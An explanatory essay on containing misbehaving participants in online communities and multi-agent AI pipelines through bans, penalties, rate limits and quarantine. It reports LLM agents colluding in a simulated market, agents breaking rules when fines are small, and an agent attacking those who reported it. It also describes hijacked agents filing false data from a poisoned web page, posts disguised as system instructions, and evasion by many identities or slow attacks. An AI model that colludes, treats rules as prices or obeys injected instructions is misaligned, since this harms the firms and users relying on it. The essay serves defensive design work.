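A platform's ban contains people only on that platform, so Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues (2024) measured attention across the web in *Deplatforming Norm-Violating Influencers on Social Media Reduces Overall Online Attention Toward Them*. They studied 165 bans of 101 influencers and compared them with people who had not yet lost their accounts. A year after a ban, Google searches for the influencer were 63% lower than they would otherwise have been, and views of the influencer's Wikipedia page were 43% lower. Temporary bans also reduced attention. The bans contained influencers by reducing the attention they received, which can happen without any improvement in their behavior.

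People who follow a banned figure or forum to another site may behave worse there. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues cite research showing that former members of the forums closed in 2015 became more toxic on Voat, a rival site, and that people banned from Twitter became more active and more toxic on Gab. These sites have smaller audiences, so the total harm may still fall. A firm that expels an agent from one pipeline should check whether the agent still has access to another.

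Offenders can also return to the same site under a new name. Saleem and Ruths found that members of r/fatpeoplehate responded to its closure by creating replacement forums and posting their material in existing ones (*The Aftermath of Disbanding an Online Hateful Community*, 2018). Reddit's administrators and the moderators of individual forums shut down these efforts within one to two days. Over the next two months, the members were about 1.75 times as likely to stop commenting as a random sample of users. The closure might have achieved much less if the replacements had survived.

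Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick analysed the general problem in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001). If new names are free, an offender can always escape a bad record by taking a new name. A community then has to distrust every newcomer, which is unfair to the honest ones. Charging for entry or giving each person only one lasting identifier would reduce the problem. The payroll firm can avoid it inside its own pipeline by letting only the orchestrator admit agents, but an open network of agents can't restrict entry this way.

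### Do penalties work on agents?

The best evidence that they can comes from a simulated market. In *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), two agents ran competing firms that sold the same two products. Each round, the agents chose how much of each product to make, and prices fell as total output rose. The firms could collude without communicating if each left one product to the other.

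The researchers ran the market 90 times under each of three arrangements. The first had no rules against collusion, and the second put a written ban in the agents' instructions. The third enforced the rules with warnings, then fines of 35% to 100% of a round's profit, then suspension from the market.

| Arrangement | Runs with strong or severe collusion | Runs with severe collusion |
|---|---|---|
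| No rules | 71.1% | 50.0% |
| Written ban | 68.9% | 44.4% |
| Enforced penalties | 24.4% | 5.6% |

The written ban on collusion made little difference overall, and pairs of GPT-5 Mini agents colluded more with it than without it. Enforcement reduced collusion in all six combinations of models, mainly without containing agents, since the system issued 427 fines but only 12 suspensions.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues explain the result with a standard condition for deterrence:

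chance of a penalty × size of the penalty ≥ gain from breaking the rule

If collusion earns a firm an extra $500 a round and the chance of a penalty is 40%, the penalty has to cost at least $1,250 to offset the gain. The agents in this experiment were well placed to act on such a calculation because they were pursuing profit, kept notes between rounds, and received a notice of their current status before every decision.

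That notice also told the agents how to return to good standing, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the fines from the effect of the advice. It also doesn't rule out that agents learned to look innocent, because the program that detected collusion relied partly on the same measures of market division that the researchers used to score the results.

The results from Hyland-Wood and colleagues' simulated town are less encouraging. The table totals five runs under each arrangement and lists Anchor, the agent that committed most of the crimes, separately.

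| Arrangement | All crimes | Crimes by agents other than Anchor | Crimes reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| No enforcement | 191 | 39 | 3 |
| Punishment if a report happened to be proven | 267 | 18 | 43 |
| Punishment with certain proof | 260 | 9 | 11 |
| Blocking | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The other agents committed fewer crimes when punishment was possible, which is at least consistent with deterrence, but Anchor committed more. Anchor was instructed to "manufacture productive conflict", and in its reasoning it treated a report as more conflict. It also attacked the agents that reported it. Agents reported few crimes in these runs, partly because they had to go to a police station to report them. When Hyland-Wood and colleagues let them report from anywhere, the punished agent typically committed its next crime one simulated hour later, about as soon as it could act again.

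Peer punishment has worked poorly among LLM agents in public-goods games, where each player decides how much money to put into a shared pot that benefits everyone. Free riders benefit from the pot without contributing their share, and people often contribute more when they can pay to punish them. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) found no such increase among agents at any model size tested. The agents tended to punish the wrong players, and players that contributed more received more punishment.

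*Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) let agents choose each round between a group that allowed punishment and one that didn't. According to Hyland-Wood and colleagues, reasoning models often avoided the group with punishment and contributed little, while some other models joined it and cooperated. Both experiments are good reasons not to let a suspected agent's peers impose penalties on it.

### When mentioning a penalty backfires

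Too small a penalty can make an agent less obedient. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, asked twelve models to choose a supplier of printer toner for a company. The cheapest supplier charged $2,800, and the cheapest with an environmental certificate charged $5,200. When the models were told only that the law required a certified supplier, ten always chose one, and the other two did so 96% and 83% of the time.

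The researchers then told the models that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400. Gemini 3 Flash's compliance fell from 100% to 34%, and Gemma 4's from 100% to 48%. Five models still obeyed every time. The deterrence condition explains the drop, because breaking the law saved $2,400 and an unlikely fine of the same amount costs less than that on average. Once there was a fine, some models stopped treating the law as a requirement and treated it as a price, as parents did in a well-known study of a daycare centre that began fining them for late pickups. Gemini's compliance returned to 100% when the fine was likely and raised to $7,200.

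Telling the models that another company had been fined worked better. When the instructions described the law without commanding obedience and the fine was small, Grok 4.1 Fast complied 8% of the time. Its compliance rose to 92% when the instructions also mentioned another company's fine, and Gemini's rose from 12% to 80%. News that another company had escaped an audit significantly reduced compliance in two models.

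Each combination had at most 25 trials, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Okamoto and colleagues also tested only statements about penalties and did not impose any. Still, a firm that tells its agents "unauthorised changes may lead to suspension" could be making the rule less effective than a plain prohibition, so it should test both wordings on the model it uses.

### Warnings an agent cannot remember

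In COSMOS, a simulator of social media conversations, a warning depends on the agent's memory. In *Evaluating Online Moderation Via LLM-Powered Counterfactual Simulations*, Fidone, Passaro and Guidotti (2026) gave 30 agents the personalities and backgrounds of imaginary users and had them post and comment. The simulator ran every conversation both with and without moderation. When an agent wrote something toxic in the moderated version, the simulator either stored a warning in that agent's memory or counted the offence towards a ban.

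Across five simulations, a standard warning changed total toxicity by between −6% and +5%. Warnings tailored to each agent's personality did somewhat better, reducing toxicity by up to 11%, though one simulation showed no improvement. Banning agents at their second toxic post cut toxicity by roughly half but also removed 45% of all content, so it was little better than chance at separating toxic posts from harmless ones. Banning them only at the ninth toxic post preserved 96% of the content but reduced toxicity by only about 6%.

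COSMOS is weak evidence about people. The agents all ran on one small model with its safety restrictions removed, about 7% of their posts were unusable, and nobody checked whether real users respond to warnings in the same way. The simulator also left out likes, follows and social ties. COSMOS is more useful for showing how a warning affects an agent. Both versions of a conversation used the same random seed, so an agent given the same input produced the same output. A warning could change an agent's behaviour directly only because the simulator put it into the agent's later prompts.

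The payroll researcher may start each month with an empty memory, in which case a warning from the orchestrator in March won't affect the April run, however harsh it is. The firm could save the warning and add it to every future run, but a specific instruction such as "Check which year the table covers" would be more useful than "you have received two warnings", because a malfunctioning agent could use it to avoid the mistake.

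### Hijacked agents and their replacements

Giving a hijacked agent memory doesn't make it easier to deter. The attacker gains from the false tax rate, while the payroll firm loses the agent's work if the orchestrator suspends it. The attacker's penalty in the deterrence condition is therefore close to zero, so even certain detection would not deter the attack. A warning may help the attacker by revealing which notes the detector caught.

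Banning the researcher and starting a new one may not help either. If the replacement uses the same model and instructions and reads the same poisoned web page, it may well file the same false rate. Banning a human troll removes the person who wanted to make trouble, but banning an agent may leave the cause of its error in place. The firm has to find and remove that cause before starting a replacement.

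Taking away the agent's credentials contains it regardless of its memory or motives. The orchestrator also has to cancel any access the agent passed to others and stop any agents it launched. This is much easier if every agent has its own credentials. If the researcher and the coder share a password, the firm can't lock out only one of them.

Penalties can still deter the people behind an agent, as Johnson's untested ladder of sanctions assumes. A company that sells tax research to the payroll firm has a reason to fix its agent if false rates cost it money or the contract. This works only if the firm can identify the operator, so Wikipedia's requirement that every bot account name its operator is useful. Evidence from human communities applies more directly to operators than to agents, because operators are people. A supplier that considers a suspension unfair may respond as Wikipedia's editors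 did, so the firm should explain what the agent did wrong and give the supplier a way to appeal.

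## Limiting how often a participant can act

A rate limit works without the offender's cooperation. Software counts a participant's actions and refuses or delays any above the cap, so even a hijacked agent that doesn't remember warnings has to slow down.

### Limits on people

On Twitch, a live-streaming site, moderators can turn on slow mode, which makes each viewer wait a set number of seconds between chat messages. In a 2017 study of millions of Twitch messages, Joseph Seering, Robert Kraut and Laura Dabbish found that restrictive chat modes discouraged spam, while bans discouraged a wider range of behaviour. This is roughly what one would expect, since limiting how often viewers can post doesn't prevent a single insult.

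Many sites set tighter caps for new accounts, which have no record and may belong to a banned user. Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, appears to have done this. An undated copy of its instructions on the website Implexa allows new agents one post every two hours and established agents one every 30 minutes. The social network Bluesky sets its caps high enough that typical users should never reach them, but a bot that likes every post on the network will. According to Bluesky's *Rate Limits*, an account may use up to 5,000 points an hour on posts, likes, follows and similar actions.

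Wikipedia's three-revert rule forbids an editor from undoing other people's work on the same page more than three times in 24 hours. The software allows a fourth revert, but an administrator may then block the editor. The rule therefore relies on deterrence, unlike slow mode, which contains participants by making them wait between messages.

WhatsApp lets users forward a message to no more than five chats at once. De Freitas Melo, Vieira and colleagues (2019), in *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?*, tested such limits in an epidemic model built on data from Brazil, India and Indonesia. The limits delayed the spread of misinformation considerably but did not stop highly viral content from travelling through public groups.

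If every recipient passes a message to ten new people, the fourth round of forwarding reaches 10,000 people. If every recipient passes it to five, the sixth round still reaches more than 10,000, so the lower number delays the spread without stopping it. The message dies out only if recipients pass it to fewer than one new person each on average, the same condition (R below 1) that applies to faults in a pipeline. The delay is still useful if somebody uses the time to correct the message.

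### The token bucket

Software often enforces a rate limit with a token bucket. The bucket holds up to B tokens and gains r new ones per minute until it is full. Each action uses up one token, and an agent with an empty bucket has to wait. In T minutes, an agent can use the tokens it started with plus those that arrive, so the most it can do is

actions ≤ B + rT

Suppose the payroll firm gives its researcher agent a bucket of 5 tokens that gains 2 a minute, and someone detects a hijacking 10 minutes after it begins. The agent can take at most 5 + 2 × 10 = 25 actions in that time. Without the limit, it could take 600 at 60 actions a minute.

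B allows a short burst, which an honest agent may need when it files several notes together. Over longer periods, r has far more effect on the total number of actions. If nobody notices the hijacking for a day, the same bucket allows 2,885 actions, so how well a rate limit contains the damage depends on how quickly the hijacking is detected.

Malfunctioning agents are the easiest to limit because they don't look for a way around the cap. This bucket would have limited the faulty Wikipedia bot to at most 245 edits in the two hours when it made nearly 1,000.

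Twenty-five actions may still be too many, because a single false tax rate can put the wrong figure on the website. How much the limit helps depends on how likely each attempt is to succeed. The table gives the chance that at least one attempt succeeds, assuming the attempts are independent.

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | With 600 attempts | With 25 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 45% | 2.5% |
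| 1% | 99.8% | 22% |
| 10% | Almost 100% | 93% |

A rate limit works well against attacks that take many attempts, such as guessing passwords or trying hundreds of versions of a hostile message, but it does little to stop an agent whose first false note will be believed.

If the firm's limit counts notes, a researcher can put 500 false rates in one note and use only one token. Bluesky avoids this problem by counting every record an account changes, even when a single request changes many of them. The payroll firm could also require more tokens for riskier actions, so that reading a page uses none, filing a note uses one and publishing uses five. With a bucket of five tokens, the publisher could then make only one change before it had to wait.

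### Six rule changes on Moltbook

The largest body of evidence on limits for AI agents comes from Moltbook. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) covers 1.3 million posts by more than 120,000 agents on the site, and 6.7 million comments by agents, all written between 27 January and 9 March 2026.

Moltbook can change what its agents do by editing a text file. Its agents use OpenClaw, a program that runs in the background on the owner's computer and regularly wakes the agent to work through a list of tasks. One task is to download a checklist from Moltbook's server and follow it. Two more files describe what agents can do on the site and which rules apply. Zerhoudi and colleagues compared 41 archived copies of the three files and found six changes to the instructions. They treated each change as a natural experiment, comparing the seven days before it with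 the seven days after it, or the four days after it for the last change.

| Date in 2026 | Change | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January | At most 100 comments a day, with 20 seconds between them | No visible effect |
| 5 February | Agents check the site every 30 minutes instead of every few hours | Posts that received any comment fell from 90.1% to 32.0% |
| 8 February | In their first 24 hours, new agents may make 3 posts, 20 comments and 1 community | First-day actions per new agent fell from 32.9 to 4.0, or by 88% |
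| 14 February | No cryptocurrency promotion in the main community | Cryptocurrency posts there fell from 24,055 to 4,167 a day, or by 83% |
| 25 February | New posts require a maths puzzle, and agents may follow others more freely | Posts rose by 160%, and the share flagged as spam rose from 8.3% to 15.6% |
| About 1 March | A new checklist, including "Do NOT post just because it's been a while" | Posts fell by 48% |

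General advice seemed to have little effect. The files had long encouraged agents to upvote helpful posts, but 97.3% of comments received no upvotes. Comment upvotes rose after the March checklist first made upvoting an explicit step. Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that hard constraints work on agents but soft guidance does not.

### Problems with the Moltbook evidence

The conclusion may be right, but the six changes are weak support for it.

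Nearly all of the 88% drop under the caps on new agents came from comments and other actions besides posting, which fell from about 29 per new agent to 0.4. Posts fell only slightly, from 3.78 to 3.57. An average of 3.57 is impossible if no agent could post more than three times in its first day, so either the cap didn't hold for every agent or the study started counting an agent's first day later than Moltbook did.

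The cap on comments also does not fully explain the fall to 0.4, because it allowed 20. It could have had that effect if a few very busy newcomers had written most of the comments. But comments were collapsing across the whole site, including among established agents that the new caps did not cover. Comments peaked at 2.2 million in a single day between 4 and 6 February, just before the caps, and dropped below 10,000 a day on 11 and 12 February, just after them. A new agent would probably have commented less that week even without the cap.

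The ban on cryptocurrency promotion has a similar problem. Cryptocurrency posts fell by 83%, but their share of posts in the main community fell only from 40.5% to 35.7%. Those figures imply that all other posts there fell by about 79%, so most of the drop was not specific to cryptocurrency. The share did fall to 15.1% by the week before 25 February, which suggests that the ban had some effect, but the following week it rose to 53.1%, higher than before the ban.

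Several changes also overlapped. The caps on new agents came three days after agents started checking the site more often, and the cryptocurrency ban came six days after the caps, so each seven-day window contains the effects of more than one change. On 25 February, Moltbook introduced the puzzles and relaxed the rules on following at the same time, so it is impossible to tell how much each contributed to the surge in spam.

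The biggest difficulty is that what Zerhoudi and colleagues call a "hard" constraint is sometimes just a clear instruction, which an agent could ignore. The cryptocurrency ban was a sentence in a file, and so was the request not to post merely because time had passed. They attribute the 48% drop in posts to that request. They worked from archived text, which shows the limits Moltbook announced but not which ones its servers enforced.

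Even explicit steps had mixed results. After upvoting was added to the checklist, the share of comments with an upvote rose only from 4.4% to 4.8%, and the share of posts with one fell slightly. The same checklist listed replying to comments on an agent's own posts as the top priority, but the share of threads in which the post's author took part fell from 13.1% to 12.7%. Four days may have been too short to see a change.

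Hyland-Wood and colleagues' simulated town is better evidence for enforcement than Moltbook is, because the researchers controlled which runs had the blocking rule. Moltbook adds a reason to distinguish written rules from enforced ones when judging whether a limit works.

### Thousands of posts in a minute

In Moltbook's first week, two accounts far exceeded a posting limit that existed only in writing. A copy of the site's instructions on MuleRun, with an address dated 30 January 2026, allows one post every 30 minutes, or about 100 posts a day for two accounts. According to *When Agents Talk*, the accounts, named Hackerclaw and thehackerman, made 7,179 posts on 31 January, 4,999 of them within a single minute.

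The copy comes from a third party and may not match what Moltbook's own servers held that day. But *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) also reports that the site then had no rate limits to stop one operator from posting thousands of times a minute.

Most of the posts repeated a slogan offering to trade upvotes. The other 1,884 contained text disguised as system instructions, meant to make any agent that read it upvote and follow the accounts. One person probably controlled both accounts through a script. A token bucket rate limit on Moltbook's server would have blocked nearly all of these posts without checking their content. Stating a limit in the agents' instructions would not have worked, because the script never had to read them.

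Moltbook began requiring a verification test in early February. *When Agents Talk* notes that people could still get past it by hand or with a language model, so the test made posting slightly harder but did not limit how often a participant could post.

### Making an agent read before it acts

Sometimes an agent does harm by acting too early. In those cases, making it wait until it has the right information helps more than capping how often it acts. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested this in MAMUBench, a benchmark of 74 scenarios in which agents working for different people share a scarce resource.

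In one set of scenarios, 4, 8 or 16 agents fill a shared food order or arrange a group booking. One user has a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish or eating early because of a medication schedule. A run succeeds if the final order or booking meets that request. A single agent acting for all users succeeded about twice as often as a team with a separate agent for each user.

The teams' main problem was timing, because the agent placing the order often checked out before reading its messages. In 94–99% of the runs that ended in an order, somebody had sent the request to that agent, but the message had reached its context in only 47–67% of those runs. The order matched the request 56–68% of the time when the request was in context, compared with 19–36% when it was not.

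Paliskara and colleagues then repeated failed runs under different rules. Some runs will succeed on a second try by luck, so they also repeated the failed runs without changing the rules.

| Rule in the repeated run | Claude Opus 5: failures rescued | Claude Sonnet 5: failures rescued |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 45.5% | 30.3% |
| Only a designated lead may check out | 47.4% | 29.4% |
| Checkout blocked until the agent has read its messages | 73.1% | 62.3% |
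| The same block, plus notes on each item and sign-off from each user's agent | 78.9% | 72.0% |

After adjusting for chance, the block turned about 28 more of every 100 failures into successes with Opus 5, and 32 more with Sonnet 5. Putting one agent in charge of checkout didn't help by itself, presumably because the lead agent could also act too soon.

Written house rules helped less reliably. They told agents not to check out until everyone had something in the order, and not to change another person's items without asking that person's agent. In new runs, the success rate rose from 44% to 58% for Opus 5 and from 37% to 61% for Sonnet 5, well below the 88% and 75% that a single agent achieved. More than 90% of the harmful edits to other people's items still came before any message from the owner's agent. These figures are not directly comparable with the table, which covers only runs that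 had already failed.

Another part of the same study gives good reason not to dismiss written instructions. Agents had to find appointments for urgent patients at a fully booked clinic, and they often offered a later date or a place on a waiting list instead. Three specific instructions, including one not to substitute anything for a same-day visit, raised the success rate from 70.5% to 95.3% for Opus 5 and from 65.3% to 91.8% for Sonnet 5. Both teams then did better than a single agent handling every patient without those instructions.

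So precise instructions can work very well on agents that are trying to do the job, but none of the agents in MAMUBench was hostile. A compromised agent could read all its messages, satisfy the block and place the wrong order anyway. It could also stop an honest agent from ever checking out by sending it messages so often that one was always unread. A firm using such a block would need to cap how many of each sender's messages could hold up another agent.

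### Many identities and slow attackers

A limit on each account does little against someone with many accounts. In the payroll example, each agent was limited to 25 actions in 10 minutes. An attacker with 24 agents could take 600 in that time, as many as one agent with no limit.

Security researchers call multiple accounts controlled by one party Sybil identities. Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Agents in the Wild*, found signs of coordination, such as shared naming patterns or duplicate posts, among 13.7% of 27,269 Moltbook agents. One operation posted the same cryptocurrency text 2,411 times under 136 names, an average of only about 18 posts per name. At one post every 30 minutes, each account could have made that many in about nine hours.

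Sources disagree about how many people were behind Moltbook's agents. Li cites the security firm Wiz, which found about 17,000 human accounts behind a claimed 1.5 million agents. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 99.99% of the X accounts linked to agents controlled only one agent each, and concluded that most of the noise was not coordinated. However, one person can open several X accounts, so a limit of one agent per X account would not have stopped a person from running several agents.

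Moderators who block new accounts one pattern at a time may have to keep adding blocks as the attacker adapts. In September 2026, somebody used software to create accounts in bulk on Mastodon, a social network made up of independently run servers. IFTAS, an organisation that supports moderators on such networks, warned in *“Boom Protocol” Spam* (2026) that the attacker had changed approach several times within days and had quickly overcome each countermeasure. It asked moderators to share details privately in case the attacker was reading their posts.

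Any agent that launches others should have to share its tokens with them, even where the orchestrator controls which agents join a pipeline. Otherwise, the researcher could get around its limit by starting 24 helpers.

Another solution is to put the limit on the resource being protected. The payroll firm could allow ten changes a day to its tax rates, no matter how many agents request them. An attacker then gains nothing by creating new identities, but one agent can use up the day's changes and block the others.

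The limit can also apply to the recipient. *The Inbox as a Coordination Primitive for LLM Agent Societies* (2026) simulates agents that can read only so many messages and need a rule for choosing among them. An agent might read the oldest first, read the newest first, or pick from a list with one line per message. Senders might also attach a stake, which they get back if the recipient reads and answers the message. A reading limit caps how many messages from fake agents one recipient can read. But a flood can still push honest messages out of the queue, particularly if the recipient reads them in order of arrival. Stakes make flooding harder to sustain because the attacker loses the stake on each message that recipients don't answer.

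An attacker that acts slowly can evade a rate limit without extra identities. If it files one false note a day, it will never reach a limit of two a minute or trigger a detector for sudden bursts. A second limit over a longer period helps a little. Bluesky, for example, combines its hourly limit with a daily limit of 35,000 points, less than a third of what the hourly limit alone would allow in a day. But any limit that leaves an honest researcher room to work will also allow one false note a day. Stopping it requires a check on the note itself, such as the payroll firm's sample salaries.

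### The cost to honest agents

People type slowly, so a site can cap how often they post without many of them noticing. Honest agents often work in bursts, so they are much harder to distinguish from attackers by speed. Suppose a new law changes 40 tax rates overnight. With a bucket of 5 tokens that gains 2 a minute, the researcher needs 17.5 minutes to file 40 notes, which is tolerable. If the firm cut the refill rate to 2 an hour to contain attackers better, the same work would take 17.5 hours, and the website would show wrong rates for most of a day.

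Wikipedia lets an editor who is undoing obvious vandalism go past three reverts, since a strict cap would favour a vandal with more patience or more accounts. A pipeline could likewise keep a separate allowance for reporting faults, so that a reviewer that had used up its tokens could still raise an alarm. A general exemption for urgent work would be a mistake, because a compromised agent would claim that its work was urgent. It is safer to have agents ask a person, or a program outside the pipeline, for more tokens and say what they are for.

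When agents share a limit, somebody also has to decide whose work goes first. In another part of MAMUBench, 4 to 16 agents shared an overnight computing budget too small for all their users' jobs. Teams of separate agents achieved 30% of the best possible value with Opus 5 and 12% with Sonnet 5, while a single agent managing everything achieved 64% and 32%. In larger teams, many agents never acted. Adding a lead that ranked the jobs by value improved the results at every team size, and with four or eight users the teams then did better than the single agent.

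The same remedy worked when four agents competed to get code changes approved before a deadline. Teams achieved 81% of the possible value with Opus 5 and 78% with Sonnet 5. Both rose to 97% when a lead and all the agents knew the release manager's priorities and the lead dropped the least important change at the start. A firm that puts a shared cap on its agents should tell them which work comes first, or an urgent correction may wait behind routine updates.

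## Quarantine: cutting a participant off from the rest

Quarantine separates a suspect from the other participants until somebody has examined it. Unlike a rate limit, which a slow attacker can stay under, it works however fast or slowly the attacker acts.

### What Reddit's quarantine does

Reddit applies quarantine to whole forums. Members of a quarantined forum can still post, but Reddit removes the forum from search results, recommendations and general feeds. Visitors see a warning and must choose to continue. Boing Boing's *Reddit 'quarantines' white supremacist, incel, holocaust denier, and other gross subreddits* (2018) quotes the policy, under which these forums also earn no revenue and their moderators can appeal the quarantine. Reddit hoped to stop people from stumbling on offensive material and to make members reconsider their behaviour.

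In *Quarantined! Examining the Effects of a Community-Wide Moderation Intervention on Reddit*, Chandrasekharan, Jhaver and colleagues (2020) studied two forums that Reddit had quarantined. Reddit quarantined r/TheRedPill, an anti-feminist forum with more than 250,000 subscribers, in September 2018. It quarantined r/The_Donald, a pro-Trump forum with more than 750,000 subscribers, in June 2019. They compared the 180 days before each quarantine with the 180 days after it. To account for trends across Reddit, they ran the same analysis on 100 related forums for each quarantined forum.

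They measured hateful language by counting uses of 1,300 misogynistic terms on r/TheRedPill and 100 racist terms on r/The_Donald. As a check, one of them read 100 posts from each forum that contained a listed term, and judged 87 of the r/TheRedPill posts misogynistic and 82 of the r/The_Donald posts racist.

| Change after the quarantine | r/TheRedPill | r/The_Donald |
|---|---|---|
| New users posting | −79.5% | −58.2% |
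| Total posts | −52.4% | +3.7%, not unusual among related forums |
| Use of hateful words | No significant change | No significant change |

The related forums also drew fewer new users, with average drops of about 41% in one set and 32% in the other. Chandrasekharan and colleagues think the quarantines probably depressed activity there as well. If a wider trend was responsible, the quarantines themselves reduced new users by less, roughly 65–70% for r/TheRedPill and 29–39% for r/The_Donald. Either way, the publicity did not bring in the crowd of curious newcomers that some people had feared.

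### Stopping spread without reforming members

The quarantines kept new people out but did not change how existing members talked. Copland (2020), in *Reddit quarantined*, reached the same conclusion about r/TheRedPill and another misogynistic forum, r/Braincels. Quarantine isolated the hateful material without reducing it inside the forums, and many users left for less regulated sites.

In *Make Reddit Great Again*, Trujillo and Cresci (2022) followed r/The_Donald for 30 weeks before and 30 weeks after its quarantine. Core users wrote 27% fewer comments there than the earlier trend predicted, and users as a whole wrote 11% fewer. Chandrasekharan and colleagues probably missed this decline because they measured the change at the moment of the quarantine, when activity briefly spiked.

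Severely toxic comments by core users became less common immediately, but the improvement began to fade within days. After about six months, these comments were more common than before the quarantine. The simplest explanation is that the benefit wore off, although Trujillo and Cresci blame the quarantine for the long-term rise. Their evidence is weak, because toxicity was already rising beforehand and, by their own estimate, severely toxic comments were 6% less common over the whole period than they would have been without the quarantine.

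The effects outside the forum were also mixed. Core users wrote 18% fewer comments elsewhere on Reddit than expected, but the share of their news links that led to unreliable outlets rose from 67% to 72%.

In February 2020, Reddit allowed only approved users to start new discussions in r/The_Donald. Activity there stopped within weeks, and many members moved to their own website. This restriction is closer to what a pipeline needs than the quarantine was, because it took away most members' ability to post instead of warning visitors about what they would read. A warning label gives an agent little protection, since the labelled text still enters its context.

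Isolation can also make a group more uniform. Shen and Rosé (2022), in *A Tale of Two Subreddits*, compared r/The_Donald with r/ChapoTrapHouse, a left-wing forum that Reddit quarantined in August 2019. They estimated users' politics from the other forums where they posted. In both forums, users who did not share the forum's politics posted much less after the quarantine, and fewer of them joined. The number of new users who shared its politics did not change significantly. A firm that quarantines several agents should therefore also separate them from one another, or they may keep confirming each other's errors.

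If quarantine made members doubt their beliefs, some of them might have looked for help in leaving. Russo, Styzcen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Content Moderation Lead Users Away from Fringe Movements?*, found little evidence that quarantines increased participation in r/exredpill, a support forum for people leaving r/TheRedPill and similar communities. After Reddit banned two similar communities, r/Braincels and r/MGTOW, activity in r/exredpill rose by 88% and 65% respectively. Posting in a support forum doesn't prove that someone has changed their mind, but the contrast is one more reason to doubt that quarantine reforms people.

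An agent is even less likely to reform in quarantine, because its instructions and memory stay as they were until somebody changes them.

### Holding work for review

Quarantine can apply to a contribution instead of its author. Several Wikipedias use a system called FlaggedRevs, which puts edits by newcomers and people without accounts in a queue. Readers see the last approved version of the page until a trusted volunteer checks the new one. Edits by trusted users appear immediately. On the German Wikipedia, an account becomes trusted automatically after at least 300 edits, 30 of them with comments.

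Tran, Champion and colleagues (2022), in *The Risks, Benefits, and Consequences of Prepublication Moderation*, studied 17 Wikipedias for a year before and a year after each one adopted prepublication moderation. The number of bad edits visible to readers, counted as edits that somebody later undid, fell by well over one standard deviation of the usual monthly variation. Review kept more bad edits from reaching readers, but the quality of the edits people submitted did not measurably improve.

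The side effects were smaller than critics had expected. People without accounts may have edited somewhat less, and newcomers were very slightly less likely to return. Tran and colleagues could not rule out moderate effects, because the 17 communities varied widely. Still, holding an edit seems to discourage people less than the outright rejections that drove newcomers away from the English Wikipedia.

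The main drawback is delay. When Tran and colleagues wrote, the German Wikipedia had almost 20,000 reviewers, and the median wait for an edit by someone without an account was two hours. The Russian Wikipedia had about 2,400 reviewers and a median wait of more than 13 days. A pipeline's queue can grow the same way. If ten notes arrive every hour and the checker can handle eight, 48 notes will be waiting after a day, and the newest will wait another six hours.

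The payroll firm could copy FlaggedRevs by having the coder agent use the last approved tax rates until someone checks the new ones. This is safe only while the old rates are still correct, so notes about a change in the law should go to the front of the queue. The firm should not copy the exemption for trusted contributors, because an attacker can hijack an agent with a good record.

### Quarantining an agent step by step

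Suppose the payroll calculator fails its check against the sample salaries, and the firm suspects that somebody has hijacked the researcher. Blocking only one of its outlets would leave it others, so the orchestrator has several things to do:

1. **Stop routing its messages.** The orchestrator no longer delivers anything from the researcher, so the coder cannot act on new claims. It also stops sending the researcher other agents' work, in case the attacker wants information.
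2. **Freeze its write access.** Otherwise, the researcher could put the same false rate in the shared notes for the coder to find later. The firm can give it a private copy of the files if an investigator wants to watch what it does.
3. **Suspend its credentials.** A researcher that cannot reach its colleagues may still be able to log in to an outside service. The suspension has to cover any helpers it started and any access it passed on. If the attacker may have copied a password, the firm has to replace it.
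4. **Hold its pending output.** Notes that the researcher has filed but nobody has used go into a separate folder, with a record of when they arrived and what they drew on. Work that other agents have already built on those notes may need repair.
5. **Give its task to another agent.** The replacement starts from the official tax notice and receives none of the suspect's notes.

The orchestrator should complete everything except the handover within seconds, since an agent can do a lot in a minute. No step should depend on the suspect agent's cooperation.

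The firm should also save the suspect agent's memory and logs before restarting it. A restart might clear the fault, but it could erase the evidence of how the attacker got in.

A quarantined agent's task is easier to hand over if it is clearly defined. Anthropic observes that agents work together efficiently when they can treat one another as tools, with defined inputs and outputs. Another agent can immediately take over a task like "Read this notice and return each rate with the date it takes effect", but "Carry on with the research" is much harder to hand over because the suspect agent may be the only source on what it had finished, and its account may be false.

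### Isolating agents, messages or connections

*Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research up to June 2026, sorts attacks by the boundary where isolation first fails. Four of its five boundaries separate an agent from its user, its tools, the actions it carries out and other agents. The fifth separates the whole system from its environment.

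Each boundary sets limits on trust, authority, capability and access to stored information. Isolation fails when something exceeds those limits, not whenever something crosses the boundary. For example, a researcher agent may read a web page for information, but isolation fails if text on the page starts to control what the agent does.

In that example, isolation first fails between the system and its environment. The false note to the coder is a later effect, which Jing and colleagues call propagation. Isolating the researcher stops the propagation but doesn't change the web page.

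To stop a fault passing between agents, a firm can isolate the agent, hold particular messages or cut particular connections.

| What the firm isolates | Example | What the firm has to know | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent | The researcher loses its messages, files and passwords | Which agent is bad | Its good work stops too |
| Messages | One suspicious note waits for a check and the rest go through | Which messages are bad | A better-disguised message gets through |
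| Connections | Nothing can pass from the coder to the publisher | Which routes lead to serious harm | The fault may take another route, such as a shared file |

Jing and colleagues cite no experiment that directly compares all three. They say that researchers have studied isolation between agents less systematically than attacks through users or the environment. They suggest that dividing up memory, separating privileges and monitoring the network may be more durable than filtering messages. This is plausible, since a filter has to recognise every bad message, while an agent without access to a file cannot alter it, whatever its messages contain.

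Isolating agents can leave tasks unfinished, though, as the test by Xu and colleagues suggests. The detector that isolated suspects in that test was also less accurate than the one that corrected them, so isolation may not account for the whole gap in completed tasks.

The best choice probably depends on what the firm knows. If an otherwise reliable researcher files one strange note, holding that note is enough. If the firm sees signs of a hijacking, it should isolate the whole agent, because an attacker whose first message fails can send another.

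Cutting connections is most useful when nobody knows which agent is at fault. The payroll firm can close the route to the publisher as soon as the calculator fails its check. The researcher, coder and reviewer can keep working while the firm investigates, and nothing new reaches the website.

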